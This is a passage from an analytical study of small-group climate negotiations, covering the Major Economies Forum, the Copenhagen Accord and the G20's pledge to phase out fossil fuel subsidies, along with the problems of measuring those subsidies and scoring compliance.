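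This helps to explain what China and India wanted first. According to Reuters' source, they asked for deep cuts by rich countries by 2020, and for plans to finance poor countries' response to floods, heatwaves and rising seas. Politicians who made a promise for 2020 might still be around when it came due, unlike those who made one for 2050. Suri's *CLIMATE CHANGE*, an analysis written at the summit, reports that developing countries proposed that rich countries cut emissions by 40 percent from 1990 levels. The United States was offering 17 percent from 2005 levels. The Arizona Daily Star reported that 40 percent was also the top of the range a UN scientific panel had recommended, so the demand was not outlandish, but no American government could have met it.

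Some delegates blamed the unlucky absence of the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, who had flown home to deal with ethnic violence in western China. A European official told Ennis and Flynn that without him the Chinese "cannot move anywhere". His absence probably ruled out a last-minute deal, but it doesn't explain India's opposition or the lack of the 2020 targets that both countries had asked for. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, gave a more informative explanation, saying that emerging countries seemed willing to accept long-term goals if rich countries agreed to tough targets for 2020.

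The forum's developing members promised prompt action that would bring about "a meaningful deviation from business as usual", meaning lower emissions than they would otherwise have had, and all 17 members promised low-carbon growth plans. The World Resources Institute counted these as major concessions. But the declaration ties the developing countries' action to support from richer ones and describes development and poverty eradication as their "first and overriding priorities". It also says that members would increase public spending on clean-energy research "with a view to doubling" it by 2015. It contains hardly any other figures, and Suri called it "a declaration of words, not numbers". Members had said they would try to settle the missing 2050 figure before Copenhagen, but they did not, and the accord reached there does not contain one either.

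L'Aquila is close to a direct test of the claim that small numbers make agreement easier. The 175 or so countries that Naím wanted to leave out were absent, but two of the largest emitters still blocked the goal. China alone produced about a quarter of the world's fossil CO2 by then, so the other members could hardly set a global goal without it. The G8 had agreed more easily, but most of the burden its members did not agree to bear would have fallen on countries outside the group.

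### Few common positions

Happaerts and Bruyninckx asked whether the forum had the expected benefits of a small group: a more workable membership, a narrower focus and more flexible decisions. They concluded that it was little more than a discussion forum. Its agenda was almost as wide as that of the UN talks. Its members included most of the main antagonists in those talks, who brought their disputes with them, such as whether Kyoto should have a second round of targets. Members therefore reached hardly any common positions. The exception was climate finance, on which they had a fairly clear view but immediately passed the subject to the G20.

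Some participants also thought the forum unprofessional because venues changed at the last minute, and complained that too little information came out of the meetings, even to those who took part. After a closed session in April 2010, Hsu (2010) suspected that the gap between developed and developing countries was widening, regardless of what had happened in the session.

The study is a working paper, and its section on the forum draws on one of five master's theses. The researchers read the forum's summaries and the few publications about it, and interviewed members of the Belgian delegation to the UN or forum talks. Belgium had no seat of its own in the forum. Belgian officials would know whether meetings were well run and what came out of them, but they could easily have missed an exchange between the American and Chinese envoys over dinner. The evidence on the lack of common positions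 is better, because governments that reach one usually want to publish it.

Happaerts and Bruyninckx also criticize the forum for leaving out the least developed countries, the small island states and the oil producers. This is a fair objection to its legitimacy, but it is in tension with their other criticisms, because including those countries would have added to the conflicts that the study identifies as the cause of the forum's lack of results. Their main conclusion is that the distribution of interests within a group matters more than its size, which fits what happened at L'Aquila.

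Although Happaerts and Bruyninckx conclude that the forum was unlikely to play any significant role, they also suggest that small-group discussions with rising powers may have paved the way for pledge and review, which the UN talks moved towards from Copenhagen onwards. If so, the forum had a large effect without ever producing a common position. But the United States and several rising powers had favoured pledge and review beforehand, so the forum may only have helped them discover how much they agreed.

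### The negotiators' case

American participants in the forum describe its value quite differently. Dialogue Earth's *How the Major Economies Forum facilitates ambitious climate action* (2022) makes their case by drawing on Daniel Reifsnyder, a former State Department official. He said that the forum allowed frank conversations at a very high level and produced breakthroughs among key people. In his account, even unwritten breakthroughs changed what governments expected of one another and gave negotiators informal ways around a problem.

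According to the article, the forum gave Stern and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, a place to talk before they had a more exclusive channel. It also let American and Indian officials deal with each other before they set up a joint working group, and it helped bring about a joint statement with Brazil. In the article's account, these bilateral deals then laid the foundations for the Paris Agreement.

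Stern's interview supports part of this. He recalls that the word "internationalized" came out of a forum meeting, as a term for the idea that a country should submit its climate commitments to the UNFCCC instead of merely announcing them at home. China accepted that idea in the last hours at Copenhagen. Global Energy Monitor also traces the draft text that circulated at Copenhagen under Denmark's name to discussions at the forum, which Denmark had attended. But Stern also says that China had not agreed to the idea before that final meeting, so six sessions of the forum had not secured the concession, and Obama had to obtain it in person.

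Stern's account gives less support to the claim about Xie. He first met Xie in Washington in mid-March 2009, about two weeks before Obama announced the forum, and remembers the visit mainly for the relationship it began. To explain how they came to work so closely in 2013, he cites their constant meetings, visits to each other's home towns and a baseball game in Chicago. The forum gave them more occasions to meet, but the two governments could evidently arrange others when they wanted to talk.

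### CORSIA and the last year of meetings

In 2016 the forum's members discussed two agreements that other bodies were about to conclude. One was the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), which the member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted that October. CORSIA requires airlines to offset growth in emissions from international flights above a baseline by buying credits for emission cuts made elsewhere. States could volunteer from 2021, and most of those with large aviation sectors must take part from 2027. National inventories leave out the emissions the scheme covers, so a group of major emitters could not have dealt with them by adding up its members' national targets. The other agreement, adopted the same month in Kigali, phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), strong greenhouse gases used in air conditioners.

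Dialogue Earth credits the forum with a positive role in the early discussions of aviation and HFCs. Two reports from IISD (2016), a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, list both subjects on the agendas for the meetings of 24 April and 23 September. This is good evidence that members discussed them, but not that the discussions had any influence. By September, ICAO's governing council had already sent its proposal to the organisation's full assembly, a step that the United States and China welcomed in a bilateral statement earlier that month (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2016). The September session can therefore have had little influence on the text, although it may have helped to gather support. The early discussions are more likely to have mattered, but they are the hardest to document.

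The old disputes continued at the April meeting, even after Paris. India's environment minister, Prakash Javadekar, called on developed countries to ratify Kyoto's second round of targets and warned against bringing the Paris Agreement into force early. India ratified the agreement in October 2016 anyway, and it took effect in November. Indian and American leaders also met separately in those months, and there is no public evidence that the forum in particular changed the government's mind.

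The KU Leuven study appeared before the deals the negotiators cite, so it cannot settle whether they are right. A better test would compare governments' positions before and after particular meetings, using internal notes or earlier drafts. Accounts from Chinese, Indian and Brazilian participants would be especially useful, because the favourable accounts come largely from officials of the country that ran the forum. It would also help to test Happaerts and Bruyninckx's view that the same talks could have taken place at the G20, since its membership is almost identical. On present evidence, the forum did little to resolve disputes among its members. It is plausible that the forum made some later bargains easier, but the evidence consists of a few ideas that can be traced to it and many participants' recollections.

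### How the meetings stopped

The September 2016 meeting, which Secretary of State John Kerry chaired in New York, appears to have been the last of this period. Donald Trump became president in January 2017 and announced in June that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. By then the forum was idle. Climate Home News' *China, EU and Canada to take lead on climate at Montreal meeting* reported in 2017 that nobody had scheduled new meetings, and according to Dialogue Earth the forum stayed dormant for four years. The United States had always called the meetings, and the forum had no secretariat to do so instead. The other 16 members had not voted to end it or fallen out over it.

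How other governments responded to the forum's disappearance offers some evidence of what they had valued in it. In September 2017 the EU, Canada and China convened their own climate meeting in Montreal. DW's *EU, Canada, China convene climate summit in Montreal* (2017) reported that they did so partly to head off American obstruction at the next COP. The EU and China still disagreed over transparency rules for carbon accounting, but they thought regular talks among ministers were worth rebuilding. They were less attached to the forum's small size. The European Commission (2017) announced that 34 economies would attend, twice the forum's membership.

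## The Copenhagen Accord of December 2009

Five months after L'Aquila, a few leaders negotiated a climate deal during a UN conference and then asked everyone else to adopt it. This is the closest episode to a test of Naím's magic number, because governments tried both small-group and full-membership negotiations at the same two-week conference.

### The full conference, 7 to 17 December

Governments had given themselves two years to prepare a new agreement for Copenhagen. When the conference opened, the main negotiating text ran to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets around disputed passages, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009).

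Disputes over procedure took up much of the second week. On 14 December the African and least developed countries, backed by the rest of the developing-country bloc, called for a halt to most of the talks, complaining that informal ministerial meetings had left out new Kyoto targets for rich countries. Two days later the Danish hosts announced that they would propose their own compromise texts. China's delegate objected that the hosts could not "put forward text from the sky", and the argument took up another day.

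On the evening of 17 December, the EU and many others, including Colombia and the Marshall Islands, proposed moving to a small "friends of the chair" group. The developing-country bloc wanted any such group to be open-ended, with each negotiating group choosing its own representatives. Venezuela rejected a selective format because countries within the same negotiating group disagreed. At 3 a.m. on 18 December, the last scheduled day, most drafting groups reported little progress.

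### About 30 countries, then five

By then 115 heads of state and government had arrived. The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who had taken over as the conference's president that week, convened informal talks among the major economies and representatives of regional groups. Nobody kept an official list of participants. The American delegate later put the number at about 30 countries, while Venezuela's delegate put it at 25, including 14 developing countries. Grenada represented the small island states and Lesotho represented the least developed countries, so the group was broader than Naím's list of top polluters.

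China's premier, Wen Jiabao, was in Copenhagen but did not attend the leaders' meeting, according to the New Statesman. The writer Mark Lynas, who was in the room, recalled that the leaders had to wait several times while the Chinese delegate phoned his superiors (reprinted in Terry's *How do I know China wrecked the Copenhagen deal?*). Papua New Guinea's delegate later complained that some developing countries had sent "public servants" instead of leaders, and blamed them for removing much of the accord's substance.

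On Friday evening Barack Obama joined Wen and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa in a separate meeting. The four countries had recently formed a negotiating coalition called BASIC, after their initials. Their main dispute with the United States was over verification, meaning whether outsiders could check what developing countries reported about their own emissions policies. They compromised on a new phrase, "international consultations and analysis", which nobody had yet defined. China also agreed to submit its commitments to the UNFCCC, as Stern had wanted.

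No European leader took part in this meeting, although the EU was the world's third-largest emitter. Reuters' *Some poor nations slam accord* (2009) attributes the deal to Obama and "major emerging economies". Circle of Blue's *Climate Deal Not Accepted By All* describes the five as negotiating with 20 other nations. Both accounts are consistent with a larger group working on the text and a smaller one settling the last disputes.

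The EU's absence fits poorly with the idea of choosing members by their emissions. China, the United States and India produced 48 percent of the world's fossil CO2 in 2009, but Brazil and South Africa each produced far less than the EU. They took part because they were allied with China and India. The five could reach a deal without the EU because it had already offered more than the others wanted to accept, and the remaining dispute was between other countries. The five were the states whose disagreement was holding up a deal. Choosing members on that basis differs from Naím's criterion and may be better for breaking a deadlock.

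Obama announced the agreement to the press and left for Washington. Many delegates first learned of it on the internet.

### The text

The accord has 12 paragraphs and two tables, both of them empty.

The leaders recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, much as they had at L'Aquila, and went slightly further by agreeing that deep cuts were required to stay below it. But they set no date for world emissions to peak and no emissions target for 2050. The accord mentions the 1.5°C limit that the small island states wanted only as something to consider in a review due by 2015. The UN climate secretariat's summary, *Copenhagen Climate Change Conference*, notes strong convergence on 2°C but no agreement on how to achieve it in practice.

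The UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) included tables in which developed countries would enter economy-wide emissions targets for 2020 by 31 January 2010, and developing countries would enter the actions they intended to take. The poorest countries and small islands could act voluntarily if they received support. Each developed country also entered its own base year, so the headline percentages were not comparable. The United States was offering a 17 percent cut from 2005 levels, while the EU wanted developed countries to cut by 30 percent from 1990 levels.

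Under the Accord, developing countries would check the actions they funded themselves and report every two years, subject to the new international consultations under guidelines that respected "national sovereignty". Actions that other countries funded would be subject to international verification. Developed countries' emissions cuts and financing would be verified under rules that the full conference adopted.

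Developed countries promised an amount "approaching" $30 billion for 2010 to 2012. They also committed to a goal of jointly mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 if developing countries took meaningful action and were transparent about it. The money could be public or private, and no country had to provide a particular share.

These sums came from outside the five. Speaking to the full conference on behalf of the African Group, Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, had asked for $10 billion a year for 2010 to 2012 and $100 billion a year by 2020. On the opening day, the EU had called for about €100 billion a year by 2020. The accord kept Meles's totals but dropped his condition that at least half of the long-term money go to the least developed countries and small islands.

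### The missing division of cuts

Suppose that staying below 2°C requires the world to cut its emissions by an amount G, and that each country i pledges a cut of pᵢ. A treaty that divided the burden would contain a rule for setting each pᵢ so that

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≥ G

The accord sets a temperature limit, which implies a total emissions cut, G, and leaves blank spaces for countries' pledges, but nothing in it ties the pledges to the limit. If the pledges add up to half of G, every country has still done what it agreed to do, and none has to make up the difference.

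Such numbers had been proposed. A group of developed countries led by Australia had supported halving world emissions by 2050, the goal that China and India blocked at L'Aquila. Lynas blamed China for the weakness of the accord. Physics Today's *How and why did China wreck the COP15 climate deal?* (2009) reports that he claimed in the Guardian that China had deliberately humiliated Obama. His account of what Chinese delegates resisted in the larger meeting is useful, and L'Aquila makes it more believable, but he was in no position to observe their motives. He was also certain that without the Chinese in the room the others would have reached a deal that environmentalists would have celebrated. They might have, but it would not have covered the country that produced 26 percent of fossil CO2.

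Falkner concludes that the accord succeeded because its negotiators avoided the hardest questions, especially how to divide the burden. On this reading, Copenhagen is consistent with L'Aquila, since at both the major emitters could agree in a small group as long as no one's share of the cuts was at stake.

### Why the conference only "took note"

Rasmussen presented the accord to the full conference at about 3 a.m. on Saturday and gave delegates an hour to consider it. The conference decides by consensus, so he needed every objector to give way. Bodansky (2009), in *Sleepless in Copenhagen*, names five countries that did not: Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua. Other accounts add Tuvalu. The American delegate put the number at "five or six".

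| State | Objections to the content | Objections to the process |
|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | No scientific basis, no international insurance mechanism, no guarantee that Kyoto would continue | Leaders had announced a deal before the conference saw it |
| Bolivia | No effective commitments; wanted a 1°C limit | Sixty minutes to decide on "the lives of millions of people" |
| Sudan | A 2°C limit would be disastrous for Africa; the $100 billion was "a bribe" | The developing-country bloc, which it chaired, had insisted on texts negotiated by all parties |
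| Venezuela | Supported objections to the text | Only 25 of 192 countries took part, and nobody had authorised Rasmussen to negotiate the accord |
| Cuba | Offering money for adoption was "blackmail" | Supported Bolivia's complaint |
| Nicaragua | Wanted the original negotiations to continue | The text was merely a submission from the countries that wrote it |

Reuters reported that Venezuela, Bolivia and Cuba also argued that the accord would do little about global warming. None of the six objecting countries was a major emitter, and the large emitters could not have accepted some of their demands. Bolivia, for example, wanted developed countries to pay 6 percent of their GDP into a fund for adapting to climate change. Bodansky writes that Sudan, Venezuela and Bolivia had been obstructive throughout the conference and that Cuba and Nicaragua joined them on the last night. A more open process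 might therefore not have won over Sudan, Venezuela and Bolivia.

Delegates spent the night arguing over what kind of document the accord was. Costa Rica suggested issuing it for information only. Nicaragua suggested issuing it as a paper from the countries that had negotiated it, but India objected because the Indian head of government had negotiated the text. Britain proposed adopting the accord and recording the names of those who objected, but Rasmussen replied that the consensus rule did not allow it. He suspended the session at 8:03 a.m.

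At 10:35 a vice-president of the conference, Philip Weech of the Bahamas, proposed that the conference "take note" of the accord, and nobody objected. This acknowledged that the accord existed without adopting it. Countries that supported the accord could add their names in writing. The version published in March 2010 lists 114 parties, including all five that made the final deal, the Maldives and the Marshall Islands. Saudi Arabia and Grenada, which had taken part in the leaders' talks, are not on the list.

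### The dispute over legitimacy

Defenders of the small group can cite its speed. The leaders produced a usable text in about a day, whereas two weeks of talks among more than 190 parties had produced heavily bracketed drafts. Most of the countries outside the group accepted the result. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the spokespeople for the small island states, the least developed countries and the African Group recognised the process as legitimate and urged the conference to adopt the accord. Delegates applauded when Mohamed Nasheed, president of the Maldives, pleaded for its adoption.

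But the two methods differed in more than the number of people. The leaders could make concessions that their officials could not, and they faced a deadline within hours. They also had finance figures that the wider conference had already discussed, and they left out the question of how to divide emissions cuts among countries. Copenhagen shows that a few leaders can quickly settle a short list of disputes, but it is weak evidence that having fewer negotiators would have been enough.

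Critics replied that a few governments had no right to present the rest with a finished deal. Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, called Obama's announcement "negotiation by media", according to Inside Climate News' *Obama's Copenhagen Pact Unravels*. Bolivia's delegation complained that a small group believed it had the authority to impose its document on everyone else. Happaerts and Bruyninckx argue more generally that the growing influence of the rising powers has sidelined other developing countries.

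*15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, by the American climate policy institute C2ES, notes that the accord's formal standing and the basis for the new funds remained uncertain. The uncertainty over the funds mattered most to the poor countries that were supposed to receive them. Australia and others asked the conference to help carry out the accord, but China, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Bolivia opposed the legal provision cited in the request.

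Hours after China's premier had made the final deal, China's delegate questioned the legal significance of associating with a text that a "very small group" had negotiated. South Africa's delegate asked the conference to record that the accord had come from outside the UNFCCC process. The American delegate asked how countries that had been in the room understood the words "have agreed". Because the accord lacked formal standing, even the countries that had negotiated it could easily distance themselves from it.

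The damage to trust is harder to measure. The secrecy and the early announcement plainly angered many delegates, but the Danish draft and the disputes over Kyoto had already done so. The most vulnerable countries had representatives in the group of about 30, though none in the meeting of five, so the leaders did not entirely exclude them.

### Eckersley's council

Eckersley's 2012 proposal would make this improvised arrangement permanent. Falkner reports that her Climate Council would have between eight and 23 members, drawn from the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable countries. It would negotiate deals on emission cuts and submit them to the full conference, to which it would be accountable. The large emitters would negotiate in a smaller group, but they would need the consent of members that represented most developing countries.

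A formal mandate would answer Venezuela's complaint that nobody had authorised the talks, but it would not solve the problem of representation. Grenada spoke for the small island states at Copenhagen and stood by the accord, but Tuvalu, a member of the same group, rejected it. The African Group supported the accord, but its member Sudan did not. Giving a bloc a seat does not bind its members, and under the consensus rule each of them can still object.

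Falkner objects that adding the victims of climate change to the council would bring in the UN's existing conflicts and make agreement harder. The Copenhagen record only partly supports him. Disagreements among the large emitters were the main obstacle on the last day, and the vulnerable countries' representatives ended up defending the deal. They might have been less accommodating if the leaders had tried to divide emissions cuts among countries.

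### From Copenhagen to Cancún and Paris

A year later, the conference formally adopted most of the accord's content in the Cancún Agreements, including the 2°C goal, the national pledges, international consultations, the Green Climate Fund and the $100 billion goal. Bolivia objected again, but this time it was alone and failed to block adoption. The accord's lack of legal standing therefore delayed its main provisions by about a year.

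The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the accord's central method of letting each country set its own pledge. The parties strengthened the temperature goal to well below 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C, but they still did not divide the emissions cuts among countries. Although the small group at Copenhagen did not invent this approach, its deal showed that the United States, China and India could all accept it.

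The parties at Paris also extended the $100 billion goal to 2025. By the OECD's count, developed countries first reached it in 2022, two years late. The leaders at Copenhagen had never assigned shares, so no country had broken a promise to pay a particular amount.

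## The G20 and fossil fuel subsidies

In September 2009, between the L'Aquila and Copenhagen summits, G20 leaders met in Pittsburgh and promised to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. Each government only had to stop spending money, or giving up revenue, to keep coal, oil and gas cheap. The leaders did not set emissions targets or decide how to share the burden among countries.

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and national leaders have attended since the financial crisis of 2008. Its original members were those of the MEF plus Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. According to *Preparing the playing field* (Unger and Thielges, 2021), Mexico, South Korea, France and the United States brought climate change onto the agenda because they worried that the UNFCCC no longer produced results. China and India wanted to leave the subject to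 the UNFCCC.

Governments found it easier to agree on cutting subsidies than on cutting emissions. A government that ends a fuel subsidy keeps much of the benefit, in money saved, so it has less reason to free ride. The IEA estimated in 2010 that ending all fossil fuel subsidies would lower world CO2 emissions by about 6 percent by 2020. Aldy (2015), in *Policy surveillance in the G-20 fossil fuel subsidies agreement*, considers this a larger reduction than any Kyoto delivered.

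Aldy, an economist who had advised the Obama White House on energy, offers several reasons for a government to promise reform to 19 others even if reform pays for itself. Finance ministries run most of the G20's business and generally dislike these subsidies, so an international promise helps them in arguments with other ministries at home. Industries that benefit from cheap fuel can say that foreign competitors get it too, but they lose that argument if the competitors' governments reform at the same time. Governments can also learn from each other how to raise fuel prices without losing office.

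### What the leaders promised

The G20 leaders agreed to "phase out and rationalize over the medium term inefficient fossil fuel subsidies" while giving targeted support to the poorest. Protecting the poor makes sense, but cheap fuel is a wasteful way to do it. The Italian energy publication RiEnergia cites a review of 32 countries in which the richest fifth of households received at least six times as much from fuel subsidies as the poorest fifth.

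The leaders chose the word "inefficient" to permit some exceptions, such as help with heating bills for poor American households and support for capturing carbon from power stations. But they never defined the word, so a government could keep almost any subsidy by declaring it efficient. Some governments wanted an explicit end date, but the leaders settled on "medium term". At their Seoul summit in 2010 they loosened this further by adding that timing would depend on "national circumstances". A review that year by the consultancy Earth Track listed other omissions, including a definition of a subsidy, a way to measure wasteful consumption, and any consequence for a member that did nothing.

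The vagueness may have been necessary for agreement, as Aldy acknowledges. It also meant no government ever had to admit missing the deadline. By 2015 some members argued that the medium term ran to 2020 or beyond. Some years later Ipek Gençsü, a researcher at the think tank ODI, said in Eco-Business' *G20 still paying billions in fossil fuel subsidies* that "we are now in that 'medium term'" and that the G20 had failed to deliver.

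### What members chose to report

Under the promise, each country's energy and finance ministers would identify its subsidies, draw up a plan to end them and report to the next summit. Energy experts from all 20 members began meeting in January 2010, according to the White House, but each country reviewed its own programmes. The leaders also asked the IEA, the OECD, the World Bank and OPEC for a joint assessment.

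The results came out at the Toronto summit in June 2010. The *2010 Seoul G20 Interim Compliance Report* (2011), by the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group, lists plans from 12 countries. Seven others (Australia, Brazil, France, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United Kingdom) said they had no inefficient subsidies and so needed no plan.

Some of the 12 plans were specific. Germany would stop subsidising coal mining by the end of 2018. The United States would ask Congress to repeal 12 tax breaks for coal, oil and gas producers, but Congress did not repeal them. Others required very little. Mexico expected its fuel subsidies to disappear if it continued its current policies and market conditions held. Italy would let a subsidy expire as planned. China offered to gradually reduce one tax break on urban land used by fossil fuel producers.

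Oil Change International and Earth Track's *G20 Fossil-Fuel Subsidy Phase Out* (2010), which describes itself as the first independent evaluation, concluded that no member had taken any new action because of the pledge. Oil Change International campaigns against fossil fuels, and 14 months was a short time in which to expect results, but the plans largely support the review's conclusion. Six countries opted out of reporting in the 2011 round. Earth Track's *Phasing Out Fossil-Fuel Subsidies in the G20* found from other organisations' data that all six had subsidies, generally worth billions of dollars a year.

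Aldy compared what members reported about themselves with outside estimates for 2011. The table gives some of his figures, in billions of dollars.

| Country | Own report | Production subsidies (OECD) | Consumption subsidies (OECD or IEA) | Consumption subsidies including unpriced harm (IMF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | no figure | 61 | 112 |
| Russia | 0 | no figure | 40 | 120 |
| India | 14 | no figure | 40 | 84 |
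| China | 0 | no figure | 31 | 280 |
| Indonesia | 15 | no figure | 21 | 45 |
| Germany | 2 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| United States | 4 | 6 | 6 | 517 |

The first five countries reported $29 billion in fossil fuel subsidies, all of it in India and Indonesia, while the IEA counted $193 billion.

### Why the estimates differ

Saudi Arabia had an argument for its zero. It sells petrol at home for more than it costs to extract and refine, so the treasury pays nothing out. The IEA disagrees because the country could have sold the same petrol abroad for more. It measures this "price gap" as

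subsidy = (world price − domestic price) × quantity sold

The IMF's broader measure adds the harm that the fuel does, for example through air pollution, traffic congestion and climate change:

subsidy = (world price + harm − domestic price) × quantity sold

Suppose a state oil company makes petrol for $0.15 a litre and sells 40 billion litres a year at home for $0.20, when it could export them for $0.60. The government counts no subsidy, since the company makes a profit of $2 billion. The price-gap method counts the $0.40 a litre the company forgoes by not exporting, which gives a subsidy of $16 billion. The IMF's measure adds the harm each litre does, so if that harm is worth $0.50, the subsidy is $36 billion.

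The broader measure also explains the American figure of $517 billion. Americans pay at least the world price for most fuel, so the price gap is close to zero, but their fuel taxes are too low to cover the harm it causes. Aldy calls this approach "quite peculiar" because it treats any failure to adopt the environmental taxes the IMF would like as a subsidy. It is still the most relevant of the measures for estimating how far fuel prices are from what would be best for the climate, but it is a poor test of the Pittsburgh pledge, which did not include taxing pollution.

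The OECD instead lists individual measures, such as budget payments and tax breaks, and adds up what they cost. This captures support for producers, which the price-gap method misses because such support leaves the pump price unchanged. But the OECD measures tax breaks against each country's normal tax, so a country that taxes fuel heavily and exempts farmers has a subsidy on this measure, while one that hardly taxes fuel at all has none.

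These differences matter when comparing totals over time.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2011 | $55 billion to $90 billion a year | OECD countries' own support measures |
| 2009 | $312 billion | Consumption subsidies by the IEA's price gap, mostly in developing countries |
| 2011 | About $500 billion | The world, by the price gap |
| 2011 | About $2 trillion | The world, including unpriced harm (IMF) |
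| 2022 | $1.3 trillion | The world, explicit subsidies only (IMF) |
| 2022 | $7 trillion | The world, including unpriced harm (IMF) |
| 2023 | $794 billion | G20 governments only |

The figures for 2022 come from Hizliok, Monsignori and Scheer, who write that 15 years after Pittsburgh the G20 countries had failed to make progress and that subsidies had largely increased. The figure for 2023 comes from IISD's *Solo Acts* (2025). None of these rows clearly shows whether countries kept the pledge, because the price gap rises and falls with the oil market. If the export price in the example drops from $0.60 to $0.40, the subsidy halves to $8 billion, though drivers still pay $0.20. The IEA's own total was $558 billion in 2008, when oil was expensive, so 2009 is an unusually low starting point. The IMF's explicit total more than doubled in the two years to 2022, an unusually high end point because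 Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices and many governments had stepped in to protect households.

IISD reports that the G20's emerging economies nearly halved their fossil fuel subsidies in 2023, while its advanced economies, which had urged the others to cut subsidies for years, increased theirs by almost 15 percent. World fuel prices fell that year, so much of the emerging economies' reduction probably had nothing to do with reform. Falling prices less easily explain the advanced economies' increase.

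### Peer review

In 2013 the leaders added a voluntary, "country-owned" peer review, in which a few members would examine another member's subsidies. According to Aldy, the review covered only the subsidies that the country under review had chosen to phase out, unless it agreed to a wider look. Outside experts and non-G20 countries could take part only with its permission.

China and the United States were the first to volunteer for peer review, and published their reports in 2016. The American report listed 16 inefficient subsidies, nearly all of them tax breaks for producers, and the Chinese report listed nine. This was real progress for China, which had reported only one tax break in 2010. Germany and Mexico went next, followed later by Indonesia and Italy. The reviews improved the available information, and two governments that disagreed on much else let each other's officials inspect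 their tax codes. But the reviewers could not make governments act on their findings, and the US Congress had already declined to repeal the tax breaks listed in the American report.

Aldy sees a further weakness in holding such reviews at the G20. A summit covers everything from bank regulation to trade, and a leader who wants another country's help on an urgent subject is unlikely to press that country about its diesel prices. But the crowded agenda may also have made the promise possible, because leaders could accept it as one item in a package they liked.

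### One concrete commitment in six summits

Happaerts and Bruyninckx, who found few common positions at the MEF, also examined the final declarations of six G20 summits, from Washington in 2008 to Cannes in 2011, and sorted each climate commitment into one of four types.

| Type of commitment | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirms another institution's role or asks it to act | 21 |
| Repeats an earlier commitment | 4 |
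| Hollow: says members will commit to something but not to what | 6 |
| Concrete and measurable | 1 |

Two thirds of the commitments therefore concerned the work of other bodies, usually the UNFCCC or the development banks. The number of paragraphs with climate commitments grew from one at the Washington summit to eight at Cannes, but the commitments did not become more concrete.

The subsidy pledge came closest to being a concrete commitment. The coders' examples of a measurable commitment are timed goals and specified targets, and "medium term" hardly specifies a time. The Pittsburgh text set a real deadline only for producing plans, which members were told to do within a year. Most met it, in some cases only by saying that they had nothing to plan.

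The G20 Research Group counts far more commitments. The Global Solutions Initiative reports the group's figures for energy, which show 155 commitments by the end of 2018, including 16 at Pittsburgh and 42 at Hamburg in 2017. Energy is a broader subject than climate, and the group counts many statements that the Belgian researchers would call hollow. Credible counts can therefore support either the claim that the G20 is active or the claim that it is idle.

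### Did members keep the promise?

The Toronto group also scores whether members keep their commitments, and members appear to do well on energy. *G20 Energy Commitments and Compliance* (Warren 2016) found an average score of 73 percent across the 16 commitments the group had assessed by then. Happaerts and Bruyninckx cite a score of 65 percent for the subsidy pledge.

They also cite Lang, who in 2011 found several errors in the Toronto calculation and concluded that the pledge had not led any G20 country to make real reforms to its subsidies.

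Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The group gives each member −1, 0 or +1, takes the average s, and converts it into a percentage as (s + 1) / 2. If every member scored 0, the result would be 50 percent, and a score of 65 percent corresponds to an average of only +0.3.

In the G20 Research Group's interim report on the Seoul summit, members averaged +0.16, or 58 percent. The analysts judged members that claimed to have no inefficient subsidies only on support for the poorest, not on reform. Some of the actions they counted had nothing to do with fuel subsidies. Australia got +1 partly for climate aid to the Caribbean and Indonesia and for planning a carbon tax, and Brazil got +1 after one of its states gave new houses to poor families.

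The seven members that claimed to have nothing to reform averaged +0.57, while the 12 that had submitted plans averaged −0.08, or about 46 percent. Of those 12, only Canada, Mexico and Russia received full marks, and China, Germany, Italy and Turkey received the lowest score. The positive overall average was therefore due entirely to the members that claimed to have nothing to reform.

Later scores are no easier to interpret. The leaders repeated the pledge at the 2020 Riyadh summit. The G20 Research Group and CIIR's *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2021) gave them 55 percent in July 2021, and the same groups' *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Final Compliance Report* (2021) gave them 70 percent less than four months later. Five members had moved up, including the United States, which went from the lowest mark to the highest. Subsidy systems rarely change that quickly, so the scores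 must depend heavily on which announcements fall within the assessment period and which of those the analysts notice.

But better scoring would not settle the dispute, because the Toronto group checks whether members kept their promises, while Lang asked whether the promises caused them to act. If reform is in a country's own interest, as the pledge's supporters argue, some members would have reformed without the pledge and would score well anyway. India and Indonesia both cut fuel subsidies after oil prices fell in 2014. Cheap oil is the obvious explanation, since it lets a government end a subsidy without raising pump prices much. The pledge may have helped finance ministers who wanted to use that opportunity, but nobody has shown that it did.

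Lang judged the pledge only two years after Pittsburgh, which is early for a promise about the medium term. In 2025, IISD partly credited the G7 and G20 commitments for the peer reviews and for a Canadian framework to phase out inefficient subsidies, but it judged progress insufficient. The pledge also had some influence outside the G20. The leaders of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, made a similar pledge within weeks, and Happaerts and Bruyninckx report that the Pittsburgh text was useful to negotiators at the UN's Rio+20 summit in 2012.

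### Coal power, renewables and the American presidency

In Rome in October 2021, G20 leaders promised to stop publicly financing new coal power plants abroad by the end of that year, unless the plants captured their carbon. This was much more precise than the subsidy pledge. But the three main public lenders, China, Japan and South Korea, had each announced a similar step in the preceding months, so the G20 mostly recorded decisions its members had already made. The promise did not cover domestic coal plants, and China and India were building most of theirs at home.

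In New Delhi in 2023, the leaders agreed to pursue efforts to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. They assigned no national shares, so no member can be held to a specific contribution. The UN conference in Dubai adopted the same goal three months later. Its hosts had been campaigning for the goal since before the New Delhi summit, but China, India and Saudi Arabia's earlier acceptance of the wording presumably helped them.

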